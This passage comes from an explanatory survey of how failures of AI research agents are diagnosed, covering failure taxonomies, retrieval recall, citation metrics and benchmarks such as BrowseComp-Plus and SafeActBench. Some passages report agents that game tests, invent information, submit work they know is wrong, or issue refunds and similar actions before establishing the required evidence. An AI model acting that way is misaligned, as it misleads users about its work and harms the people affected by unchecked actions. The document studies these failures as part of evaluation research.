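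MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, classifies failures in systems where several agents work together, and is a forerunner of several later taxonomies. Its categories cover failures caused by system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification, including faults that belong to no single agent. If a second agent had approved the bridge answer without noticing that €3.1 million was a forecast, the failure could count as weak verification. The category for misalignment between agents does not apply when there is only one agent.

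Bi and colleagues drew partly on MAST for a scheme that also covers single agents. It has ten categories, grouped by where in the trajectory the fault appears:

- Reasoning: the agent lacks essential information, overlooks information it has, uses irrelevant or misleading information, or departs from its instructions.
- Control flow: the agent stops too early, continues after the task is complete, or repeats steps without a reason.
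- Action: the agent chooses an action that contradicts its reasoning, calls a tool incorrectly, or meets an error while the tool is running.

The bridge run has an action fault at call 4, when the page timed out, and a reasoning fault in the answer, which relies on a misleading article. The control-flow group is useful because it separates stopping too early from failing to stop. However, the scheme has no category for exceeding a budget, so an agent that did useful work but went over would be hard to classify.

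Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, use a grid instead of a list. Their tasks leave out or contradict information that the agent needs, and in one condition the agent can ask a simulated human for it. An LLM judge classified more than 3,600 failed runs by the capability that failed and by how it failed:

| Capability | Completion | Accuracy | Strategy | Self-assessment |
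|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Never makes the critical call | Invents a tool or uses wrong parameters | Uses tools in the wrong sequence | (not used) |
| Alignment | Cuts the scope of the task or games the test | Invents information to fill a gap | Pursues a different goal | Submits work despite evidence that it is wrong |
| Logic | Stalls or stops halfway | Reasons from a false belief | Takes the wrong approach from the start | Misjudges whether its work is on track |

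The grid separates faults that look alike in the final answer. If the bridge agent mistook the €3.1 million forecast for the final cost, the fault falls under accuracy in logic. If it knew the figure was a forecast and used it anyway to fill the gap, the fault falls under accuracy in alignment. Telling the two apart depends largely on the agent's written reasoning, the least reliable part of the record.

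The published percentages also need care because they are shares of the failures within one capability, not of all failures. On database tasks, when Gemini 3.1 Pro could not ask for help, 56% of its tool-use failures were failures of completion and 38% were failures of accuracy. When it could, the figures were 17.6% and 82.4%. Trinh and colleagues take this to mean that access to a human prompts Gemini to act, but mostly incorrectly. However, the total number of tool-use failures fell from 50 to 17, with failures of completion dropping from 28 to 3 and failures of accuracy from 19 to 14. The share for accuracy rose only because failures of completion fell much more.

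### Two distributions that cannot be compared

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, had agents make forecasts about research, such as which of four papers would attract the most citations, from an offline collection of earlier evidence. An LLM judge examined 1,759 runs, of which 630 were correct, 625 were wrong and 504 were incomplete because they reached the limit on messages. The judge used separate instructions for wrong and incomplete runs and gave nearly all of them one main category:

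| Wrong runs | Share | Incomplete runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 37.7% | Looping | 36.5% |
| Retrieval or tooling | 36.3% | Budget exhaustion | 28.9% |
| Stopping too early | 8.6% | Budget exhaustion through looping | 19.9% |
| Wrong format or broken constraint | 7.5% | Other | 9.0% |
| Misunderstood task | 5.2% | Tool or environment error | 4.4% |
| Misread evidence | 4.7% | Missing data or unresolved ambiguity | 1.4% |

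Separating the two groups makes sense, because an incomplete run has no final answer to check for errors. It also affects the percentages, since the 232 reasoning errors are 37.7% of the labelled wrong runs but only 21% of all 1,129 failures. The categories for incomplete runs mix symptoms with causes, since by definition all of these runs exhausted their budget. Together, the two looping categories suggest that looping was involved in about 56% of the incomplete runs.

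The results also depend on what the judge has to describe. When Ye and colleagues sorted the same failed runs by the information bottleneck the judge had noted in each, retrieval and search accounted for 52.6% of the failures and reasoning for only 3.1%, or 35 runs. At least 197 of the 232 runs labelled as reasoning errors therefore had a bottleneck other than reasoning. The two results are compatible, because an agent can fail to find a paper and then reason badly without it. But a team that saw only the first result might work on reasoning when better search would help more.

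Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, tested 11 models on 40 tasks in real computer applications, including calendars, email and notes. They allowed several labels for each run that did not pass:

| Fault | Share of non-passing runs |
|---|---|
| Tool failure | 95.4% |
| Invalid format | 75.0% |
| Falling for a trap or failing to reconcile sources | 69.7% |
| Verification failure | 59.2% |
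| Missing information | 52.6% |
| Incomplete execution | 49.3% |
| Spurious output | 44.1% |

These shares add up to about 445%, so the average non-passing run had between four and five labels. The 95.4% is the share of runs with any tool failure, whereas the 36.3% in *Proof of Time* is the share in which retrieval or tooling was the main fault. Rescaling the STAGE-Claw figures to total 100% would not make them comparable, because one event can produce several labels. For example, a run by the model GLM-5 timed out after reading its input files but before creating anything. That is incomplete execution, but the missing reminders and notes, which the task required, also fit the definition of a tool failure.

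The category names also mean different things in different benchmarks. In *STAGE-Claw*, a tool failure means that the agent's changes to an application were missing, incomplete or in the wrong place, even if the tool itself worked. For example, one agent wrote a good briefing but saved the calendar events to a file instead of entering them in the calendar. The benchmark scores the final state of the applications, so almost any failed run is likely to include a missing or wrong change. The 95.4% figure therefore adds little to the fact that these runs failed. The agents in *Proof of Time* had no such applications to update, because their task was to find evidence and make a forecast.

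### Five working categories

For research tasks like the bridge question, a reviewer can avoid many of these problems by applying five separate tests to every run, including runs that pass. The result of each test is yes, no, or not enough data.

| Category | Observable test | Data needed | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong retrieval | The agent answered without reading a page that contains the needed fact | The trajectory with page texts, and a list of pages that contain the fact | Unsupported claim |
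| Unsupported claim | Nothing the agent received or retrieved supports a statement in its answer | The final message and everything the agent received or retrieved | Wrong retrieval |
| Missing citation | A statement that needs a source has none | The final message and a rule for which statements need sources | Unsupported claim |
| Overrun | The run used more than a stated limit allows | The limit and the harness's log of calls, tokens, time and money | Non-termination |
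| Non-termination | The harness cut the run off while the agent was still working | The harness's record of how the run ended | Overrun |

The failed bridge run meets the first three tests and neither of the last two. If the newspaper had mistakenly reported that the repair "cost €3.1 million", the run would no longer contain an unsupported claim, but it would still be a case of wrong retrieval.

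Overrun and non-termination differ in a similar way. If the ten-call limit is stated only in the prompt, an agent that answers after twelve calls has overrun its budget but stopped by itself. If the harness enforces the limit by refusing an eleventh call, an agent that attempts one has stayed within the limit but failed to stop by itself.

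## Did the agent find and read the right evidence before it answered or acted?

Several problems can lead an agent to answer without reading the page it needed, and each needs a different fix. If the search tool doesn't cover the council's accounts, someone has to add them. But if the accounts were the second result and the agent never opened them, a larger collection won't help. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a poor decision about whether or how to search shows up only as a weaker answer, which doesn't show where the process went wrong.

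To locate the loss, a reviewer needs the trajectory and a list of the documents that contain the evidence, which researchers call gold documents.

### Five points of failure

| Point of failure | In the bridge task |
|---|---|
| The document is absent | The collection does not include the council's accounts |
| The search misses it | The collection includes the accounts, but no search returns them |
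| The agent never opens it | The accounts appear in the results, but the agent reads only a newspaper article |
| The agent misreads it | The agent opens the accounts and reads €4.2 million as €42 million |
| The agent attaches the fact to the wrong thing | The agent reads a repair cost correctly, but it belongs to another bridge |

A reviewer can tell whether the search missed a document or the agent never opened it by comparing the gold documents with the search results and the read calls. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) traces five failed runs by hand in this way. In three, no search returned any gold documents. In another, the correct answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid, a mosque. The search results included three of the four gold documents, but the agent opened only parts of a list of the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque". In the remaining run, the agent fetched a passage containing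 the correct answer, "Red", but answered "white".

It is harder to tell a misreading from a misplaced fact, and published schemes classify these errors differently. *EpiBench* (2026), which includes questions about figures and tables in research papers, counts matching a row to the wrong column as a misreading. *SearchAuditor* (2026) has a separate category for facts attached to the wrong entity, role, time or part of the answer. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) puts wrong values and wrong entities in the same category if the cited evidence supports the correct answer. If the bridge agent took its figure from the next row of a table of repairs, the label for that error would depend on the scheme.

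On the live web, it is hard to tell whether a needed document was available to the agent, because outsiders cannot list everything a search engine covers. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) avoids this problem by using a frozen collection of 1,062 documents, made up of 63 research papers and everything they cite. The agent writes a brief on the question behind each paper, and the gold documents are the ones that paper cites, all of which are in the collection. However, only 656 of the documents include their full text, so a particular fact could still be missing.

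The same distinction applies to agents that store notes about a user. In *MemAudit* (2026), evidence was often in the store but the agent's normal search could not retrieve it.

How often each failure occurs varies widely between models. *CIVI* (2026) tested ten models on questions about civic information. On average, the model had not searched in 34.5% of failures, and in another 37.6% it had searched without retrieving the official page. Together, these two faults accounted for 48.9% of DeepSeek V3.2's failures and 92.9% of Gemini 3 Flash's. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), where agents look for papers that could inspire new research, about half of the gold papers never appeared in the search results. Many of those that did appear were not among the agents' top choices.

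### Recall at k

The usual measure of a search engine is recall at k, the share of all relevant documents that appear among the first k results:

recall@k = relevant documents in the first k results / all relevant documents

Suppose the collection has four relevant pages about the bridge, and a search returns them at positions 2, 4, 9 and 30. Recall@5 is 2/4 = 0.5 and recall@10 is 3/4 = 0.75. Recall@k ignores the order within the first k results and the number of irrelevant pages among them.

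An agent usually searches several times, so researchers also calculate recall over the whole run by pooling the results of all its searches. If the first search returns the council notice and the minutes of a meeting, and the second returns the notice again and the accounts, the agent has retrieved three of the four relevant pages, for a recall of 0.75.

Recall over a run shows only what the search tool returned. *JevGPT* (2026) therefore calculates recall separately for the documents that a system retrieved, inspected, passed on verbatim, and cited. The paper's own system, also called JevGPT, retrieved about the same share of the gold documents as another system, Pi-Serini, but inspected more of them.

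### BrowseComp-Plus

When an agent uses live web search, researchers can't easily tell whether the agent or the search engine caused a failure, and the same query may return different results later. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses these problems by giving every agent the same fixed collection of documents.

The benchmark started with the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, an earlier set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. OpenAI's model o3 received each question with its answer and looked for pages that supported each clue. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking whether the pages were enough to answer each question, and searching for more where they were not. The remaining 830 questions have an average of 6.1 evidence documents, each supporting at least one clue, and 2.9 of these are gold documents. Gold documents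 here are those that contain the final answer. Because questions were dropped when neither o3 nor the students could find enough evidence, the hardest searches may be under-represented.

The collection also needed documents that look relevant but don't help. Chen and colleagues had a model break each question into about seven simpler queries, ran those queries through Google, and added the pages that came back. The final collection has 100,195 documents.

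They could then test a search engine alone, using the full question as the query, and test agents with different engines. BM25 is a traditional method that matches words, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a language model to compare meanings.

| What the agent had | Recall@5 of the engine alone | GPT-5: recall over the run | GPT-5: accuracy | GPT-4.1: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2% | 61.7% | 55.9% | 14.6% |
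| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 14.5% | 79.0% | 70.1% | 35.4% |
| All the evidence, without searching | – | – | – | 93.5% |

The better search engine helped both agents. GPT-5 also found most of the evidence with an engine that returned almost none of it in the first five results when given the full question. It could do this because it made more than 20 searches per question and could reword each one.

GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions when given all the evidence at the start, so most of its failures came from not finding the evidence. The contrast is sharper for Qwen3-32B, an open model that scored 10.4% with the better search engine and 83.3% with all the evidence supplied. It made fewer than one search per question on average. This test somewhat overstates what perfect search would achieve, because supplying only the right documents also removes the misleading ones an agent would otherwise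 have to sort through.

The search tool in these experiments returned only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, no gold document contained the answer in those tokens. When Chen and colleagues added a tool that opens the full document, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

Current models have nearly solved the benchmark. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, report 94.9% accuracy and 94.5% recall for GPT-5.4 with their own harness. The same model reached 84.7% with another harness, Tongyi DeepResearch, which searched the same index of passages. To check whether an agent could be answering from memory, Vuong, Pham and colleagues also tested a smaller model without tools. It scored 4.6%, compared with 80.1% when it used their harness.

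A collection of 100,000 documents is still small compared with the web. Vuong and colleagues also used a version with 57 of the questions and 553 million documents. GPT-5.4 answered 68.4% of those questions correctly, with a recall of 20.4%. Accuracy can exceed recall because many of the documents repeat the same facts, and an agent needs only one copy. This makes recall hard to compare across collections.

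### Seeing a result without opening it

An agent may answer from the short extract in a search result without opening the page. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) examines runs in which agents adopted a wrong hint they had been given. Qwen3.5 adopted the hint in ten runs. A search returned the gold page in eight of them, but the agent opened it in only three. Another model, Nemotron, adopted the hint in 21 runs and retrieved the gold page in none of them. Although both agents gave the same kind of wrong answer, Nemotron needed to find the right page, while Qwen3.5 mostly needed to open the one it had already found.

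*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that all five research systems whose browsing it could observe cited mostly pages that appeared in their search results but that they never opened. The systems may still have read parts of these pages, because search results can include page text. Some providers encrypt their search results, so an outsider cannot see how much of that text the model received.

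Agents that read the right source do much better. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) examined 769 answers to questions about clinical evidence, where each question had a key published review. The failure rate was 2.3% when the agent had read the review and 29.8% when it had never retrieved it. All 15 failures after reading came from penalties for faulty citations. But reading the review may not explain the difference in failure rates, since a difficult question could make the review harder to find and also make the answer harder. Testing the effect of reading would require an experiment that controls whether agents read the review.

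### Answering without reading

Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, ran that experiment. They used three sets of questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia passages: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The agent had a search tool, which returned five passages as short snippets, and a read tool, which returned a full passage. Each set supplied 1,000 questions, and the agent answered them under four conditions:

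- GPT-4o mini
- GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning
- GPT-5 mini with medium reasoning
- GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning and a rule that made it read before answering

This produced 12,000 trajectories, of which 3,807 ended in a wrong answer. A program went through four categories in a fixed order and gave each wrong answer the first one that fitted:

1. **Insufficient reading.** The agent read no passage, or the names in its answer appeared only in snippets, or the passages it read contained fewer than 80% of the names in the question.
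2. **Error after reading.** The agent read at least one passage that supports the correct answer and still got it wrong.
3. **Retrieval failure.** No search returned a supporting passage.
4. **Ambiguous.** None of the other categories fitted.

Because of the order of its checks, the program attributes a failure to insufficient reading when the search returned nothing useful and the agent read nothing, even though reading could not have helped.

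Roh and Han therefore also applied the first two tests independently, so that a wrong answer could show both faults. They repeated the count with two methods of recognising names: a simple pattern that matches capital letters and numbers, and the language-processing program spaCy.

| Share of the 3,807 wrong answers | Simple pattern | spaCy |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reading only | 46.5% | 50.2% |
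| Error after reading only | 21.4% | 19.5% |
| Both | 11.2% | 13.1% |
| Neither | 20.9% | 17.2% |

Roh and Han conclude from the small overlap that these are largely separate faults. The overlap is small partly because of how the faults are defined, since an agent that read nothing cannot also have gone wrong after reading. The test for errors after reading also needs a list of supporting passages. Their copy of MuSiQue lacked one, so no MuSiQue run could be counted as having both faults. Their accuracy figures imply that 2,085 of the wrong answers came from MuSiQue. Of the other 1,722, about 25% to 29% showed both. The faults are still distinct, but they occur together more often than the overall figure suggests.

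In the conditions without the rule, agents gave 980 wrong answers without reading anything. In 23.7% of these cases, the name the agent gave was visible in a snippet. In 58.5%, the name appeared in none of the snippets, so the agent was probably guessing.

### Making the agent read

Roh and Han call this rule READ-GATE. If the agent tries to answer before reading anything, the harness rejects the answer and prompts the agent to read a promising passage first. The model, search tool and reasoning setting stay the same. The gains below are for GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning.

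| Question set | Runs that had skipped reading | Gain on those runs | Accuracy on all 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 215 | 14.9 points | 79.6% → 82.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 261 | 19.9 points | 64.4% → 69.7% |
| MuSiQue | 617 | 14.9 points | 34.2% → 43.6% |

A stricter prompt didn't work as well. Under the original prompt, the agent had to read before answering unless a snippet contained the exact answer, so some of the skipped reading was allowed. Removing this exception reduced skipping on all three sets. Accuracy stayed the same on HotpotQA, fell by 2.8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and rose by 3.2 points on MuSiQue.

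Roh and Han also tried adding the text of the top passage to the conversation without waiting for the agent to request it. Accuracy changed by −0.1, −7.4 and +3.9 points on the three sets. They suggest that the agent benefits from committing to the read action itself. But the passage arrived as a user message, and the agent sometimes replied to it instead of answering the question, which may partly explain the results. On HotpotQA, the agent got 53 questions right with the rule but wrong with the added text, and in 21 of those it gave a conversational reply, such as offering to look at the question again. When Roh and Han presented the text as a tool result on 500 MuSiQue questions, accuracy rose by 5.2 points, compared with 8.2 for the rule, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

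The rule helps only agents that tend to skip reading. With medium reasoning, GPT-5 mini usually reads without being told to, and on 100 questions from each set the rule changed its accuracy by 0, −7 and −4 points. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the rule raised the share of runs that reached the ten-step limit from 15% to 35%. All eight questions there that the agent answered correctly without the rule but not with it came from runs that hit the limit.

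Reasoning more doesn't always make an agent read more of the evidence. When Roh and Han gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, it skipped reading more often on every set, by 42.6 points on MuSiQue, and got fewer answers right.

These are small, older models, and stronger agents may have less to gain. When Roh and Han tried the rule on three sizes of Qwen2.5, only one of seven combinations of model and question set showed a clear improvement. The labels also rely partly on matching words. The two methods of recognising names agreed on insufficient reading with a kappa of only 0.63, and the simple pattern found 15% of single-word names in a hand-labelled sample. This problem affects the most important results less. Runs with no reading make up 57% of the cases of insufficient reading, and a program can count them without recognising names. The accuracy gains do not depend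 on the labels.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

When an agent acts, the order of events matters more, because evidence that arrives after a payment cannot prevent it. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built SafeActBench to check what an agent had established at the moment it acted. The benchmark has 656 invented cases in six areas, including customer service, finance and healthcare, and five protocols:

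| Protocol | Cases | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy | 86 | Judge whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action, without using tools |
| V0 | 175 | Complete an investigation and then take no action |
| V1 | 131 | Establish the evidence and then take exactly one correct action |
| V2 | 132 | Take several actions in a chain, using the results of earlier ones |
| V3 | 132 | Take several actions whose dependencies can branch and join |

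Each action a has a set of requirements R(a), which the agent does not see. The support condition is

Supported(a) ⟺ every requirement r in R(a) is established before a

Suppose a customer asks for a refund of charge C2, which duplicates charge C1. Before refunding it, the agent must establish that C2 is a duplicate, is eligible for a refund, and was for $49.99. The agent looks up C1, sees $49.99, and refunds that amount on C2. The amount is correct, so a check of the final database would pass the run. SafeActBench fails it because the record of C1 is not evidence about C2. The agent was right by luck, since the same procedure would have refunded the wrong amount if the two charges had differed.

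The benchmark applies the condition using an evidence ledger, which links each fact to the tool call or instruction it came from and to the entity and state it describes. A program replays the trajectory and checks the ledger before each action. It also checks the tool, the target, the amounts and the use of earlier results. For example, if a refund returns the number R42, a later notice to the customer must use that number. The agent can gather the evidence in any order. The program uses no LLM judge and ignores the agent's written reasoning.

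To check the requirements, Lin and colleagues had two annotators reconstruct them for 120 cases without seeing the official lists. The annotators agreed well on which requirements were necessary (kappa = 0.81). In a separate audit of 300 agent actions, reviewers, all from the research team, disagreed with the program on three of the 150 it had accepted and two of the 150 it had rejected.

Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses, and ran every case three times. Overall success ranged from 37.7% for GLM-5.2 in the ZCode harness to 67.2% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code.

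In the single-action cases, agents often went wrong by acting before the evidence was complete. They did so in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they attempted an action. When agents had complete evidence before acting, nine of the ten configurations succeeded in 93.2% to 100% of runs, and the tenth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Inspect harness, succeeded in 83.3%. Agents rarely went wrong by choosing the wrong tool or filling in the wrong values.

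The runs with complete evidence may have involved easier cases, so these figures do not prove that making agents finish their investigations would raise success to 93%. The category "before the evidence was complete" also groups together agents that did very different amounts of investigation. The single-action cases required 6.5 lookups on average, and an agent that made all but one of them counts the same as an agent that made none.

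An agent also can't rely on refusing to act to pass the benchmark. On the V0 cases, where the correct outcome is no action, agents stopped before completing the required investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs. The agents in those runs did no damage, but they had not established why they should refuse.

Agents usually do better when they are given the evidence than when they have to gather it. On 100 of the single-action cases, three configurations received all the evidence and a proposed action, and judged the action correctly 95% to 99% of the time. When they had to investigate and act on their own, they succeeded on 28% to 52% of the same cases. However, every proposed action was valid, so an agent that always approved would have scored 100%. In a second comparison, with equal numbers of actions to allow, block and defer, the advantage shrank to between 5 and 22 points for seven configurations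 and reversed for GLM-5.2 in Inspect. This time, agents received the proposed action whether or not they had to gather the evidence, which suggests that much of the original gap came from having to work out the action.

### The same score with different faults

GLM-5.2 had almost the same success rate on single-action cases in both harnesses, but it failed in different ways:

| Outcome on single-action cases | ZCode | Inspect |
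|---|---|---|
| Acted before the evidence was complete | 66% | 29% |
| Took no action | 1% | 37% |
| Failed after completing the evidence | 1% | 2% |
| Succeeded | 32% | 31% |

If these were all refunds, the agent in ZCode would pay out many without the necessary checks, while the agent in Inspect would leave many customers waiting. A company would probably prefer the delays. The near tie holds only for single actions, and across all the interactive cases GLM-5.2 succeeded 6.8 points less often in ZCode.

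Lin and colleagues also tested a procedure that resembles Roh and Han's rule. Before submitting an action, the agent had to identify its open questions, look up the answers, and state the evidence for the action. On single-action cases, this raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol from 52.7% to 74.0% and of Qwen3.8-Flash from 58.8% to 78.6%, but lowered that of GLM-5.2 in ZCode from 32.1% to 27.5%. On the V3 workflows, Claude Opus 5 fell from 65.9% to 39.4%. The procedure required the agent to submit its whole workflow before seeing the result of any action, which may account for some of that drop.

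### When the evidence is missing

A trajectory shows what an agent could have known, but not whether the information affected its decision. To test this, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 single-action cases, keeping the task and tools the same. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in its associated harness.

Removing the record made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs without it. In another version of 22 of the cases, the record was available but contradicted a condition for the action, and the agents were 55 to 70 points less likely to act.

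In 65 of the 66 runs in which an agent acted without the record, it called the tool that would normally have returned it. These calls don't show that the agent asked for the missing record itself, or that it noticed the record was missing before it acted. Runs without an action don't show that the agent recognised the problem either, since some of them ended in invalid output. Each altered case ran only once per configuration. All of the cases involved a single action, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer workflows.

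Lin and colleagues then varied what they told the agents about the missing record. In one version, the requester said someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory.

| Runs with an action, out of 43 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Record missing, requester vouches for it | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Record missing, system warns that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |

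The requester's assurance made all three agents much less likely to act, perhaps because it drew attention to a record they could not find. The explicit warning had no clear effect.

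## Are the claims in the answer supported and cited?

An agent that has read the right pages can still write something those pages don't contain, or write something correct and give the reader no way to check it. Suppose the agent writes a full report on the town bridge. The report could have four different faults:

| Fault | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | "The repair cost €3.1 million", citing a newspaper that printed the figure by mistake | A reliable record of the real cost |
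| Unsupported claim | "The bridge carries 9,000 vehicles a day", when nothing the agent received gives a traffic figure | Everything the agent received or retrieved |
| Missing citation | "The repair cost €4.2 million", which the agent read in the accounts, with no source | The report, and a rule for which statements need a source |
| Bad citation | "The repair cost €4.2 million", citing the council notice, which gives only the year, or an address where no page ever existed | The page at the cited address |

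The traffic figure may be true, because the model could have learned it in training, but nothing in the run supports it. The newspaper's figure is false, even though the cited page supports it.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, instructs its LLM judge to first decide whether a report's own citations support its statements. The judge later checks the facts against other evidence, but this check cannot change the first verdict. The judge may not rely on its memory or on search snippets, and it must not treat a page it could not obtain as proof that a statement is wrong.

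(Statements about the agent's own work, such as "I checked both sources", need a different test, against the record of its tool calls.)

### Checking an answer statement by statement

Most citation tests follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Split the answer into statements, usually one per sentence.
2. Decide which statements need a citation. "I hope this helps" does not.
3. Work out which citations belong to each statement, since one at the end of a paragraph may cover several sentences.
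4. Get the text of each cited page.
5. Test whether that text supports the statement. The tester is usually an LLM judge or a smaller model trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

Suppose the bridge report has ten statements that need a citation. Six have a citation that supports them, two have a citation that does not, and two have none. Each cited statement has one citation. Then

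citation recall = statements whose citations support them / statements that need a citation = 6/10 = 60%

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations = 6/8 = 75%

Very different reports can have the same recall:

| Cited and supported | Cited but unsupported | Uncited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

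In the middle row, readers can see which four statements lack a source. In the last row, every statement appears to have one, so readers who don't open the links will trust four citations they shouldn't. Precision distinguishes these two reports, but neither measure shows whether the agent took the four uncited statements from pages it had read.

Both figures also depend on step 2. If the checker decides that the two uncited statements in the first report are common knowledge, recall rises to 6/8, or 75%. If it decides that four more uncited sentences needed a source, recall falls to 6/14, or 43%. Sentences that draw a conclusion are especially hard to judge. "The repair cost more than the council expected" may follow from two figures cited earlier in the report, and checkers can reasonably disagree about whether it needs its own citation.

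### Where the measures come from

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE. They treated almost every sentence as needing a citation, because nearly all their models' sentences contained information. A statement counts towards recall if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, support it.

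Their rule for precision is more complicated, because a sentence may need several sources. A citation is irrelevant if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it. Suppose the agent writes that the bridge reopened in 2019 after a repair costing €4.2 million, and cites the notice for the year and the accounts for the cost. Neither source is enough alone, but removing either leaves part of the sentence unsupported, so both citations count. If the citations together don't support the whole sentence, none of them count.

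The rule fails if the accounts also give the year. The notice then supports only half the sentence and the accounts support all of it, so the rule marks the notice as irrelevant, although citing it is reasonable. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes this problem and avoids it by splitting sentences into smaller claims before testing them.

Gao and colleagues found that their automatic labels matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. They also found two ways to cheat the measures. A system gets almost perfect citation scores if it copies the top search result and cites it, or if it copies only the first two sentences of that result. The first answer is unnaturally long and the second leaves out much of what the user asked for, so ALCE also scores fluency and correctness.

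### A test that ignores missing citations

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 research tasks collected from experts, half in English and half in Chinese. To test citations, an LLM judge extracts each statement that has a web address attached, merges duplicates that state the same fact from the same page, and decides whether the page's text supports the statement. The benchmark reports citation accuracy, which is the share of statement-page pairs that are supported, and effective citations, which is the average number of supported pairs per task.

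The first bridge report has an accuracy of 75% and six effective citations. If the agent added 18 statements without sources, both numbers would stay the same, but recall would fall from 60% to 6/28, or 21%. An agent can therefore do well on this test by citing only what it is sure of.

In the 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search tool had a citation accuracy of 94% but fewer than ten effective citations per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had 111 effective citations per task and an accuracy of 81%. Those systems are long out of date, but the trade-off between citing a lot and citing accurately is a reason to report both numbers.

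Missing citations are a problem in some existing research systems. *DREAM* (2026) tested three open-source systems. Smolagents Open Deep Research, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored highest of the three on factuality (58.15), writing, reasoning and coverage. But it scored only 4.78 on citation integrity, mainly because it rarely attributed claims to any source. A user who needed to check its report would have to redo much of the research.

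Bad citations can be harder to notice. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) traces many of them to search tools, which often rank pages by similarity of topic. A query about whether a treatment reduces a symptom can therefore return a paper that mentions both but found no effect. The paper describes a chemistry agent, ChemCrow, that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. It also reports that an earlier audit, DeepTRACE, found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across systems.

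### Citations within a larger score

*DRACO* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 research tasks, which the search company Perplexity based on real requests from its users. Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria for each task, and a judge marks each one as met or not. About half of the criteria concern factual accuracy, and 12% concern citations. The citation criteria mainly cover whether the report cites the right primary documents, rather than whether each sentence is supported by its source.

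| System | Factual accuracy | Presentation | Citation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.6) | 67.9% | 90.3% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 57.9% | 73.8% | 56.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54.9% | 87.1% | 51.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 51.4% | 63.2% | 45.8% |

All four systems were better at presenting their reports than at citing sources. Perplexity's own product came first, but this result calls for some caution because the company also chose the tasks.

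Scores depend heavily on which model is the judge. The same reports from Perplexity's best system scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper describes the ranking as stable, and the same system came first with every judge. Lower down, though, OpenAI's o3 system beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points when Gemini judged and lost to it by 9 when Sonnet judged. Compared with Gemini, Sonnet scored the two plain Claude models 10 and 12 points higher and no other system more than 5 points higher, which may mean it favours models from its own family.

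A system's total score on the benchmark is a poor guide to the quality of its citations. A report that failed every citation criterion but met all the others would still have a pass rate of about 88%. Totals from different testers may not be comparable either. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, it used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available. It also graded only the finished report, not the whole transcript as in the original method, and it warns readers against comparing its scores with those from the original method.

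### Finding where a citation went wrong

In many research systems, one group of agents searches, another writes notes, and an orchestrator directs the work and assembles the report. A claim can lose its source or change its meaning each time one agent passes it to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which agent was responsible.

They test each agent only against its own inputs. An agent is at fault if it adds something its inputs don't support or loses a citation, but not if it faithfully repeats another agent's mistake. The test takes one sentence the agent wrote and proceeds as follows:

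1. A judge model extracts every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If these passages do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. The judge discards the passages that have no citation and tests the sentence again. If it no longer has full support, the error is uncited input reliance.
3. The judge looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is an uncited output.
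4. The judge keeps only the passages whose citations also appear on the sentence, and tests once more. If support is now incomplete, the error is insufficient citations.

Suppose the orchestrator of the bridge report receives three notes. The first gives the cost as €4.2 million and cites the accounts, the second gives the year as 2019 and cites the council notice, and the third gives rust as the cause of the closure and cites nothing.

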